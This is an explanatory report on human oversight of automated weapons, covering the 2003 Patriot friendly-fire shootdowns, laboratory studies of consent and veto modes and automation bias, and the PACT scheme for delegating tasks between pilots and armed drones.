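4. The battalion's tactical director, the officer controlling the engagement, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. The second battery's launchers came off standby, and two missiles launched automatically.
6. The screens showed that the target had gone, and the crews celebrated. They had killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the F/A-18s.

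The crew could press a tab to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs's sources say the interceptors launched before anyone could check.

Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The interceptor, a new type called PAC-3, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile there, and the seeker detected the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

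Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a mechanism for such false tracks. A radar calculates distance from the time its pulse takes to go out and come back. In Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the problem arises when two similar radars track one aircraft and the first receives an echo of the second's pulse. If the first radar times that echo as if it were its own, it places a "ghost" at the wrong distance. The error is

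(*c*Δ*t* + Δ*R*) / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, Δ*t* is how much later the second radar transmitted, and Δ*R* is how much farther it is from the aircraft. If both radars are equally far away and the second transmits 20 microseconds later, the ghost appears 3 km beyond the aircraft. If that delay then grows by 5 microseconds every second, the ghost recedes from the aircraft at 750 metres per second, over twice the speed of sound.

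Postol presented this as a guess, but *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, gives the same kind of explanation for the F/A-18. If this explanation is right, the agreement between batteries was poor evidence of a missile, because two radars tracking the same aircraft produced the ghost track.

### What the order released

Hawley writes that the tactical director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. The order's effect depended on a second setting, the battery's engagement mode.

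| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch if an operator approves |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the order led the first available launcher to fire. In semi-automatic mode, an operator would still have decided whether to fire. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

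Keeping the launchers on standby had created a crude consent mode, since nothing could launch until a person acted. But the person consented to a change in the launchers' status, which allowed the software to attack anything it had already classified as a ballistic missile. The director was exercising mode authority without realising it. While the launchers were on standby, nothing launched in either engagement mode, so the director could not tell from the battery's behaviour which mode was active.

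Central Command's account differs. According to its summary, as reported by The Washington Post, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make the shootdown a deliberate, if mistaken, decision to fire. Hawley's version is more convincing because Riggs had already reported an order to bring up the launchers, and Hawley's team later read the inquiry documents and interviewed people familiar with the events. Central Command may have described the order by its result, the launch of the missiles.

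The crews could still veto the attack after launch by aborting the missiles, but someone would have had to doubt the track within seconds, while two batteries and a command post all agreed on it. An Army board concluded that the available evidence was sufficient to justify an abort, and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not ordering one. Hawley calls this conclusion hindsight bias. Central Command later decided against disciplinary action.

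Riggs's sources say that screens at a battery about 100 miles farther south also showed White's flight leader, in the other F/A-18, as a ballistic missile, and that the battery received orders to launch. Its officers had more time because they were farther from the supposed threat, and they held fire while they examined the flight data. The next day, screens at the battery that had shot down White showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the command post. Its officers had authority to fire but did not, because they no longer trusted the display.

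### Two aircraft in eleven engagements

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. *Machine Failing* gives three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. The third incident was on 25 March, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. No Patriot missile hit the aircraft, so 2 in 11 is the better figure for mistaken attacks.

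The two aircraft shot down also represent only about one in 20,500 of the coalition's 41,000 flights. The Defense Science Board points out that there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. At that ratio, even accurate software produces mostly false alarms. If it recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms and nine correct ones, so a missile symbol would be wrong 82% of the time.

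Crews had seen false alarms. Before the invasion, Riggs watched an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers there said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but the Army did not pass the information to units in Kuwait. The battalion knew that some missile symbols were false but had no reliable way to recognise them. The track on 2 April resembled none of the false ones it had seen.

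The crews had reasons to doubt the machine, but their training had not taught them how to act on that doubt. This complicates the claim that they trusted it blindly.

### Why a person at the controls was not enough

Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air-defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory in 2004 how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley traces the failure to decisions made years before the war.

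Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the rest to operators, paying little attention to what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operational tests showed that the software misclassified objects, but the problem was never fully fixed, and operators were not warned about it in training. Crews practised fixed drills, often with inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

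Hawley calls the result automation misuse, meaning that people rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. Psychologists have also studied this tendency in laboratories. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. US law and policy had long required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had defined the term clearly. In Hawley's experience, developers and users considered the requirement met even when a person did little more than sit at the console.

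He had warned the Army about these dangers in a 1992 paper, so he has an interest in reading the shootdowns as confirmation. But the Army's board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and operator control. The battery that held fire is a partial exception to his claim, because its officers, who had the same software but more time, used their veto.

### Was the automation at fault?

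A week after White's death, a Senate panel asked Ronald Kadish, head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, whether the cause was human or mechanical error. He answered, "I think it may be both" (Los Angeles Times, *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, likewise told Parliament that no single factor caused the Tornado shootdown. It helps to ask which repairs would have saved each aircraft.

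The British board concluded that an encrypted identification (IFF) reply would have prevented both the Tornado's misclassification and the attack on it. The Defense Science Board found that this type of IFF performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The F/A-18 case was different because the supposed ballistic missile was a false track, with no transponder to reply. Riggs's sources say the battery's screens clearly showed friendly aircraft in the area at the time.

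Better communications would probably have helped the Tornado too, since the battery could have learned more about nearby traffic. On 2 April the command post and the batteries were in contact, but they passed the same error to one another. A link to a different kind of sensor, or to someone who knew where the Navy's jets were, might have exposed the mistake. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot largely lacked such links to other air-defence systems.

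The case for training is less clear. *Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk much, because they would still have had too little time or information to overrule the software. That seems right about the F/A-18 but too pessimistic about the Tornado, where the Patriot crew had a minute and a short delay would probably have been enough to prevent the shootdown. The paper gives more weight to how the Army bought Patriot. Raytheon developed the software in a fixed sequence, and soldiers tested it only near the end, when it was too late or too expensive to change the design.

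The software contributed to both shootdowns. A descending bomber fit its criteria for a missile, and it treated the missing IFF reply as further evidence of an enemy. On 2 April it reported a missile that did not exist and, once the launchers were ready, fired at it without human approval. Faulty equipment and poor training made mistakes more likely, but automatic firing removed the pause in which someone might have checked the object's speed.

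Abandoning automation would have risked weakening Patriot's defence against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused casualties or damage. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success. It judged the missile defence a substantial success, but argued that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft.

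### What changed afterwards

The first response came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from its own controllers. The controllers were better placed to know where friendly aircraft were, but a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to request approval. Hawley considers that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that needed intercepting, so the arrangement was never tested during the war. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017, when Hawley was writing.

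A later change addressed the problem of 2 April. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before Patriot engages a track. Crews previously had to keep the launchers on standby to block automatic launches. With Weapon Safe, they can ready the launchers without also permitting them to fire.

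However, Weapon Safe doesn't help operators judge whether a track is real, and a crew that trusts the display may approve firing at a false one. Human approval also takes time. Hawley accepts that people could not keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles, so a crew facing one may have to allow automatic fire again.

The Army revised its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the software's classifications. Army researchers also built a desktop trainer, described in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, so that less experienced crews could practice complex firing decisions. But courses did not become much longer, and the Army kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Hawley's team had shown how to train crews through repeated practice on difficult cases. Units could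 buy the additional equipment, but the Army largely neglected this teaching method, which the team considered more important.

To address the Tornado's IFF problem, British commanders recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. These measures make it less likely that a pilot will fly home unaware that the transponder has failed, but they do not help a Patriot crew that sees a false missile track.

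By 2017, operators had a better way to withhold consent, but their ability to judge when to withhold it had improved less. Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, especially when testers departed from the script and gave crews unfamiliar situations.

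## Experiments on approval, veto and changing levels of automation

In a laboratory, researchers can give people the same task under different settings and compare the results. They can't rerun the Patriot shootdowns with the batteries in consent mode to see whether the crews would have held fire. Most experiments have used simulated drones and missiles, often with students as operators, and few have included a decision to fire. They test skills that such a decision depends on, such as noticing a change on a crowded screen or rejecting bad advice from a computer.

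### Manual control, consent and veto

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published a direct comparison of manual control, consent mode and veto mode in the journal *Presence*. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The software's proposals were always correct for one group and correct 95% of the time for the other. The experimenters did not tell the participants how reliable the software was.

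Consent mode had some clear performance advantages over manual control and veto mode, probably because manual control left people with too much to do, while veto mode let them carry on without looking closely at each proposal. Only twelve people took part, and the effect of the mode on their ratings of workload, awareness and trust varied with the other conditions. Consent also takes time, which limits how many drones one person can supervise.

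More automation does not always save time either. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) reviews a later series of experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In one, people supervising one or three drones had to change the drones' routes with different amounts of help from software. They took longer when the software did most of the work, because they knew it could be wrong and spent time checking it. Checking may therefore take up the time that automation was supposed to save, but operators who skip it may miss the software's errors.

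### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. A well-known experiment on this bias concerned the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile the US Navy was designing so that operators could redirect it in flight. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike, and wanted some to circle until a target appeared. An operator would then have to decide quickly which missile to divert.

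In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether a computer should recommend which missile to redirect to a new target. They trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half, after excluding six others who failed a quiz. Each student received a printed table showing which missiles could reach the target and how long remained to redirect each one. The student circled a choice while a fellow student timed the decision. In a 2004 paper on automation bias, Cummings also discussed whether computers should make such recommendations.

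Every student did the task once with recommendations and once without. The recommendations were circles beside the candidate missiles, shaded from white for a poor match to black for the best. For half the students, the recommendation was wrong because the algorithm could not take a piece of intelligence into account.

Students decided significantly faster with the recommendations but were not significantly more accurate overall (p = 0.222). They made significantly more mistakes when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024).

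This suggests automation bias, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The students given wrong recommendations also had to absorb an extra piece of intelligence, which may have made their task harder. The researchers also used a statistical test designed for paired answers, although different students appear to have received the correct and incorrect advice. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect.

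They nevertheless changed the design. In the next prototype, software would find all the missiles capable of reaching a target, a tedious task with clear rules, but would not recommend one. The operator would choose, weighing information the software might not have, such as a warning that a more important target was about to appear.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested a decision aid that advised pilots on dealing with ice during a flight. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those with accurate advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse. They recommended that, unless an aid is perfectly reliable, its display should present information rather than tell people what to do.

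Experience with a reliable system can make the problem worse. In one of the Air Force experiments, participants missed a routing error that came after a run of correct routes. When they did more of the routing themselves, the software's reliability made less difference to their performance. Kahn and colleagues find that interface design contributes to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

Following a machine that is usually right can be sensible when checking is slow. But a person who does this provides the least protection in the rare cases when the machine is wrong.

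### Losing track of the situation

To reject bad advice, operators also need to know what is happening. Psychologists call this situation awareness. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) uses a common model that divides it into three parts: noticing the relevant objects, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what they will do next. For example, an operator might see a truck on a screen, realise that it is part of a medical convoy, and expect it to stop at a nearby hospital.

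Too much work or too little can weaken this awareness. An overloaded operator cannot take in all the information. An operator with almost nothing to do becomes less alert and starts to observe rather than supervise, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. Automation can cause either, because it removes routine work but may also let one person supervise more machines.

Even attentive people can miss plainly visible changes. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) cites an experiment by Durlach on military map displays. People noticed 79% of changes in the position of icons under normal conditions, but only 37% when a distraction, such as a closing window, occurred at the same time. An alert about one drone could therefore cause an operator to miss a change affecting another.

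The operator's workload rises sharply when the machine hands a task back, because the operator must do the task while working out what has happened since they last paid attention to it. Hussein and Abbass report that people can take a long time to recover their understanding of a main task after an interruption, and that frequent switching between tasks makes them slower and less accurate.

One Air Force experiment tested a way to make switching between drones easier. When operators moved from one drone's camera to another's, the display seemed to fly up from the first drone and down to the second, so they could see how the two places related. This helped them decide better where to point the second camera, especially when they could control the high-level view themselves. But the fully automatic version took 7.5 seconds. In the earlier example of a drone that fires eight seconds after announcing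 its target, the operator would have half a second left to judge the attack and stop it.

### Automation that responds to the operator

An apparent solution is adaptive automation, in which software gives more help when people need it and less when they do not. The trigger may be an event in the mission, the operator's performance or a physical sign of strain. For example, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used electrical signals from participants' brains to switch a tracking task between manual and automatic control (*A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*).

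Parasuraman and colleagues used performance as the trigger. Their 16 participants, aged 18 to 28, each flew twelve five-minute reconnaissance missions in a simulator. They had to do four things at once:

- identify 20 possible targets seen by a drone, each within six seconds
- decide what a ground robot should do whenever it stopped
- answer radio messages addressed to them
- notice when an icon moved on a map.

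In the manual condition, participants had no help. In the static condition, software took over target identification halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it took over at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon changes so far.

| Measure | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon changes noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
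| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, rated out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Automating one task clearly helped people with the others. The questions needed only a yes or no, so people without help, who scored 29.7%, probably often failed to answer at all. The difference between static and adaptive automation was statistically significant for icon changes and workload, but not for the questions.

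The evidence that adaptation itself helped is weaker than it looks. Participants did well enough to go without help in only four of the 64 missions in the adaptive condition. In the other 60, the software took over target identification at the same point as in the static condition. Excluding the participants who went without help did not change the statistical results. The extra 15 percentage points therefore cannot come from withholding help from people who did not need it, and the experiment does not explain the gain.

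In the Air Force researchers' first tests, people did better at image analysis and other tasks when the level of automation adjusted to them than when it stayed constant. The researchers later found that the level had risen more often than it fell, because people performed well with a lot of help and so rarely met the conditions for reducing it. This was another reason for doubt, since the system was keeping people at the levels where complacency was most likely. When the researchers made it easier for the level to fall, performance on image analysis still improved.

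Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) then asked, in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, whether people might simply pay more attention when the level of automation changes, whatever the reason. They compared a group whose level followed performance with a group whose level changed on a timer. The two groups, with 24 participants in all, did not perform significantly differently. A sample this small could easily miss a modest benefit. The performance-based group also had more changes of level, so Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up that matched the changes more closely.

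The earlier results are now better read as evidence that helping people with one task frees their attention for others. They do not show that software can recognise when a particular person needs help.

If adaptive automation takes over a weapon's target selection when the operator is overloaded, an enemy could send decoys to overload the operator and push the weapon into a more automatic mode. Automating navigation or communications instead would relieve the operator without giving the machine more authority over the attack.

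### Who should change the level

Another option is to let the operator change the level of automation, which researchers call adaptable automation. Kidwell and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2012 using the Air Force's multi-drone simulator. In some trials the software changed the level of automation for image analysis according to performance, and in others participants could change it whenever they liked.

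Ruff and Calhoun report that people noticed slightly more unexpected changes when they chose the level of automation themselves, but took slightly longer to analyse images. Choosing the level may have kept them more involved while also giving them an extra task.

The choices also varied with personality. Highly extraverted participants tended to select veto mode, while less extraverted ones chose consent mode. If operators of a real weapon could also choose the mode, two people with identical orders might divide authority differently for reasons unrelated to the target. A commander could prevent this by limiting the modes available in a given mission phase.

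Any change in the level of automation, whoever makes it, creates a risk of mode error, in which a person acts on a false belief about what the machine is set to do. The Patriot officer who brought the launchers to ready may have made such an error. Two of the Air Force experiments reproduced the conditions for mode error by giving people two linked tasks, first assigning work to several drones and then changing their routes. People did better when both tasks had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other mostly manual. In the more demanding experiment, the researchers attributed this partly to people losing track of which setting applied to which task.

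This finding suggests a problem with adjusting authority precisely for every step of an attack. Even if each function is at the level of automation that suits it best, having to remember all the settings may confuse the operator.

A machine that changes mode by itself may also surprise its operator. In a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, Miller tested mode changes triggered by priorities. Performance stayed the same, but the automation surprised operators less. That could be valuable in a weapon, because a surprised operator may need several seconds to work out what the machine is doing.

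Hussein and Abbass describe a compromise called mixed initiative, in which the person normally chooses the level of automation but the machine can change it in special circumstances, such as when time is very short. With weapons, as in ship defence, the crew must then decide beforehand which emergencies justify automatic fire. Another Air Force project aimed to make it easier for operators to change the level themselves. It let a drone operator switch between flying by hand and giving a spoken command for a series of automated tasks. Nineteen drone operators rated the idea as promising, but their ratings don't measure how well they would use it under attack.

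### Measuring the person's contribution

A person can approve every attack yet have almost no influence on which attacks take place. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to measure this influence, which they call causal responsibility, as distinct from legal responsibility.

Their measure is the share of uncertainty in the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known:

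Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the outcome, such as whether the weapon attacks an object, and *Y* is the machine's contribution. In general *Y* covers everything the machine measures, concludes and selects, but for a simple weapon it can be just the machine's advice. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an event with probability *p*,

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

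A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has an entropy of 0.

Suppose a machine advises attacking half of the objects it detects, and the operator follows 98% of its advice, whether the advice is to attack or not. The weapon then attacks half the objects, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the advice, the only remaining uncertainty is whether the operator followed it:

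*H*(*Z* | *Y*) = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14.

Dividing by 1 gives a score of 0.14. The same calculation for other operators gives the following.

| Share of advice the operator follows | Responsibility score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 98% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 0% | 0 |

The last two rows show a flaw in the score. An operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin gets the maximum score, because the machine's advice doesn't help predict what the weapon will do. An operator who always does the opposite of the advice scores 0, because the advice predicts the outcome perfectly.

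The score measures how unpredictable the operator's choices are, given the machine's advice, not whether they are correct. Suppose the machine makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, half of them wrongful attacks and half missed targets. One operator finds and corrects all 20. Another rejects 20 pieces of advice at random, most of them correct. Both score 0.14, although the first has prevented ten wrongful attacks and the second has probably caused several. Telling the two operators apart requires a record of which advice was wrong, which the formula does not use.

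The flaw matters less in Douer and Meyer's own calculations, because they assume an ideal operator who disagrees with the machine only for a good reason. This operator knows how reliable the machine is, has a separate source of information about each object, and combines the two perfectly.

Even this operator often has little influence. Douer and Meyer compare how well the person and the machine distinguish targets from other objects. In their main example, one object in five is a target. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the person, the person's score falls below 0.2, because a rational person mostly follows the machine. When both are equally sensitive, the score is between 0.4 and 0.6 if both distinguish targets well, and between 0.6 and 0.8 if both do so poorly.

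The score rises again if the operator and the machine's designers disagree about how serious different mistakes are. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the score is below 0.1 if the operator and designers weigh mistakes similarly, but it can reach 0.4 to 0.5 if their thresholds for attacking differ by more than a factor of ten. For example, an operator who is far more worried about killing civilians than the designers were has good reason to reject some of the machine's advice.

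Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading. As machines improve, a person may remain only to satisfy a rule and take the blame for failures. But a person with a low score can still be useful, as was the operator who corrected all 20 mistakes. The model is better for finding where people contribute something new, which they do mainly when they have information the machine lacks. The Patriot crews generally had no such information.

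The model also gives consent and veto modes the same score, because in both the operator ultimately decides whether to attack. The calculation leaves out time, as Douer and Meyer acknowledge, so it does not capture the main difference between the two modes, which is what happens when the operator does not respond in time.

### Reassigning tasks but not moral decisions

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) treats people and machines as teammates who can exchange tasks during a mission. In this approach, people make all the moral decisions, those that affect human values such as life, safety and privacy. Machines may do other work and carry out moral decisions that people have already made.

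The researchers, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, describe reusable arrangements called team design patterns. Four of these patterns can be illustrated with a surveillance drone that may have to invade civilians' privacy by flying low over them.

| Pattern | Before the mission | During the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | – | The drone searches alone while a person watches. If civilians appear, the person decides how high it should fly. |
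| Decision in advance | A person forbids low flight over civilians. | The drone obeys. |
| Advance decision with a final check | A person sets the rule. | A person reconsiders it when the situation arises. |
| Machine alert | – | The drone recognises that civilians are present and asks a person to decide. |

Deciding before a mission gives people more time but less information than deciding during it. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore recommend making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand and leaving room for late corrections. They also suggest limiting a machine's autonomy to places where its behaviour is acceptable, for example by allowing armed ground robots on an open battlefield but not in a city.

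The experiments suggest problems with some of these patterns. Takeover requires a person to watch a machine that usually needs no help, and attention tends to lapse during that kind of watching. A machine alert reduces the need to watch, but it fails if the machine does not recognise the civilians. Deciding in advance avoids both problems if the planners foresaw the situation.

Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that the boundary between making a moral decision and carrying one out is also uncertain. They think a guided torpedo only carries out a decision people made at launch. They are less sure about a mine that recognises the sound of a particular ship, or an uncrewed boat with orders to attack anything it classifies as a threat. In the boat's case, the important judgement may be whether something is a threat, and the boat makes that judgement. Until someone settles such cases, designers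 can make little use of the principle that people keep all moral decisions.

To see how soldiers would react to this kind of team, the researchers invited eight to walk on a treadmill through a virtual town. In the scenario, an explosion had damaged a block of flats, and teams of three soldiers and five dog-shaped robots had to search for victims and possible attackers. The robots were unarmed and sometimes worked out of sight or lost contact.

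Some of the soldiers thought human control was important but did not want to approve many of the robots' actions, because that would add to their workload. They felt less in control when they could not tell what a distant robot was doing, and found it hard to distinguish friends from enemies. The researchers responded by making limited communication a requirement for the next design and by considering more decisions in advance. The trial gathered impressions of an early concept, but did not compare the patterns or measure whether any led to better decisions.

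### From the simulator to combat

The numbers from these experiments do not apply directly to weapons. Parasuraman and colleagues chose a demanding workload, so the 22.6% of icon changes that people noticed without help is not an estimate of how many a trained crew would notice. Most participants had no more than a few hours of practice, and nobody was in danger or could kill anyone by mistake. Real consequences might make people more careful, but fear and fatigue could make them less able to question a machine.

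The comparisons between automation settings are more useful than the absolute scores, especially where real accidents show the same pattern. The Patriot shootdowns, for example, match the experimental results on wrong advice from the machine.

Laboratory studies may understate over-reliance on automation. Experimenters cannot wait months for a machine to fail, so they make it fail often. In the Tomahawk experiment, half the students received a wrong recommendation on their only trial with the aid. A weapon crew may see hundreds of correct classifications before a wrong one, so it has more reason to stop checking. The simulations also rarely include an enemy trying to deceive the software or jam the operator's radio.

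A more realistic test would use trained crews, full-length shifts and errors so rare that nobody expected one. It would also be slow, because with one planted error every 20 shifts, researchers would need 200 shifts to observe ten responses, and far more to compare consent mode with veto mode.

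## Pilots directing armed uncrewed aircraft

Most people in the laboratory experiments had only a simulator to attend to. A fighter pilot who directs armed drones must also fly an aircraft, so has more reason to hand work to a computer. British researchers devised a scheme for doing this around 2000. They designed it for the pilot's own cockpit, but it also suits a pilot directing several other aircraft.

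### Six levels and a contract

The scheme is called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks, or PACT. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 NATO symposium paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, traces PACT's origins to the late 1980s. Researchers worried about pilots who blacked out in tight turns or lost their sense of which way was up, and they considered a "safety net" that would fly the aircraft until the pilot recovered. Aircrew were wary, and the idea of overriding a pilot "proved hard to sell". The Ministry of Defence's Cognitive Cockpit project therefore looked for a way to delegate tasks while leaving authority with the pilot.

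| Level | Name | What the computer does | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | At Call | Advises if asked | Ask for advice, decide and act |
| 2 | Advisory | Advises | Accept or ignore the advice, and act |
| 3 | In Support | Advises, and acts if authorised | Authorise the action |
| 4 | Direct Support | Advises, and acts unless the pilot revokes the action | Revoke the action |
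| 5 | Automatic | Acts | Interrupt |

Levels 1 to 4 are named after army terms for the support one unit gives another, which the designers expected military users to find familiar. Level 3 is consent mode and level 4 is veto mode. At level 5 the pilot can still interrupt, but the computer no longer announces each action beforehand, so the pilot must notice a mistake without a prompt in order to stop it. The computer reports failures, and gives other information on its performance only if required.

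The Defense Science Board's objection to levels of autonomy largely does not apply to PACT, because the pilot sets a level for each task rather than for the whole aircraft. Taylor and colleagues call each setting a contract, a term they borrowed from aircrew in cooperative air defence. Each contract defines what the computer may do in a task and what it must leave to the pilot.

Pilots can rely on their usual defaults or choose levels while planning a flight. In the air they can change a level with switches on the throttle and stick, a touch screen or a spoken command. The computer can also change a level by itself, but only under rules the pilot has already agreed to.

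In one example from the project, the default level for releasing chaff was 5. In certain circumstances, such as when less than 30% of the chaff remained, the level could fall, but only to 4, 2 or 0. A control display showed the current level and the permitted alternatives, and the conditions for each change could be inspected.

A rule like this moves authority between the machine and the pilot without anyone touching a switch. The pilot exercised mode authority on the ground, perhaps hours earlier, and has to remember the rule's terms during a fight. With a dozen tasks and several contingencies for each, some mode errors seem likely even if the display is good.

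### One mission, task by task

If a pilot leads several armed drones against mobile missile launchers, the contracts might look like this. A dash means that the task does not arise.

| Task | Transit | Search | Attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Searching with sensors | – | 5 | 5 | – |
| Choosing targets | – | 2 | 2 | – |
| Weapon release | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Chaff and jamming | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

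The drones fly to the area and search it without help. When their software finds a possible launcher, it shows the pilot a picture, and the pilot decides whether the object is a target. For the attack, the software proposes an approach and flies it unless the pilot objects. It also calculates when to release the weapon but cannot release it until the pilot approves. Navigation has been automatic for nearly the whole flight, but the automation of weapon release has never gone above level 3.

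If the drone lost its link to the pilot, a weapon release at level 3 would lapse because the pilot could not approve it, but an approach at level 4 would continue because the pilot could not object. The drone would then fly towards a target it had no permission to attack, risking enemy fire without any benefit. The pilot could prevent this with a contingency that sends the drone home or into a holding pattern as soon as contact fails.

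White (2001) argued in *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations* that political constraints, as well as the machine's intelligence, shape how an operator and an uncrewed combat aircraft share decisions. A government could require level 3 for weapon release even if the software had performed well at level 5.

### When the pilot cannot respond

Taylor and colleagues applied PACT in most detail to spatial disorientation, in which a pilot misjudges the aircraft's position, motion or attitude. Disorientation accounted for 20.2% of the US Air Force's most serious accidents from 1991 to 2000, and for 60 deaths. They proposed that a computer monitor the pilot's brain activity, heart rate, gaze and use of the controls, compare these with the aircraft's behaviour and the mission plan, and raise the PACT level of certain tasks under contracts the pilot had set.

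| Task | Pilot unaware of the problem | Pilot aware and trying to cope | Pilot unable to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight control | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
| Avoiding the ground | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 |
| Replanning the mission | No change | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Defensive aids | 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 |

Monitoring a pilot's body helps least in the most dangerous case, when pilots don't know they are disoriented. They may be relaxed, with a normal heart rate, so the computer has to rely on other signs, such as an unexpected loss of height. This is a reason to doubt that a machine could tell from a pilot's body alone when to take over a task.

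In the last column, level 4 leaves the pilot free to revoke an action, but an unconscious pilot cannot revoke anything, so in practice the task is automatic. That is plainly right for pulling up before the aircraft hits the ground, since almost any pilot would want it, but it would be much harder to defend for an attack. Taylor and colleagues would hand over flying, replanning and self-defence in this way, but not releasing weapons at a target.

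The project demonstrated its software at Farnborough in March 2001, in a scenario where an unexpected threat forced a busy pilot to use defensive aids and find a new route. Taylor and colleagues judge that the demonstration proved the concept feasible. They based their case for handling disorientation on analysis and a step-by-step walk through an imagined mission. The software still lacked much of the expert knowledge it would need if the pilot passed out.

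### The Tornado flights

QinetiQ, formed in 2001 from much of the British government's defence research agency, worked on applying this kind of partnership to uncrewed aircraft. In its first flight trial, described in The Engineer's *Autonomy at Qinetiq*, one operator directed a converted BAC 1-11 airliner and a group of simulated drones in a mock attack on a moving target. *In-flight demo of multiple unmanned aircraft autonomy system* reported that the company was fitting a Tornado fighter with the controls for further flights in early 2007.

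In those flights the Tornado pilot commanded four "drones". Only the airliner was a real aircraft, and the other three were boxes of hardware in the back of it, running the same kind of software. According to The Engineer's *Flight plan*, all four appeared on the pilot's screens as separate aircraft, and the pilot did not know which was real.

The airliner also carried a crew, who handled take-off and landing and monitored safety throughout, according to Innovations Report's *World first as fast jet pilot directs multiple unmanned aircraft*, a reposted QinetiQ press release. The Tornado pilot took control for the middle of each flight.

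The pilot, Squadron Leader Andy Blythe, gave broad orders, such as to search an area and report anything interesting. An onboard computer steered the airliner through its autopilot. The drones divided the work among themselves and sent back simulated pictures of possible threats. FlightGlobal reports that Blythe then prioritised the targets and authorised the drones to coordinate their simulated bombing. In PACT's terms, searching was close to level 5 and weapon release was at level 3, although the press accounts do not use these numbers.

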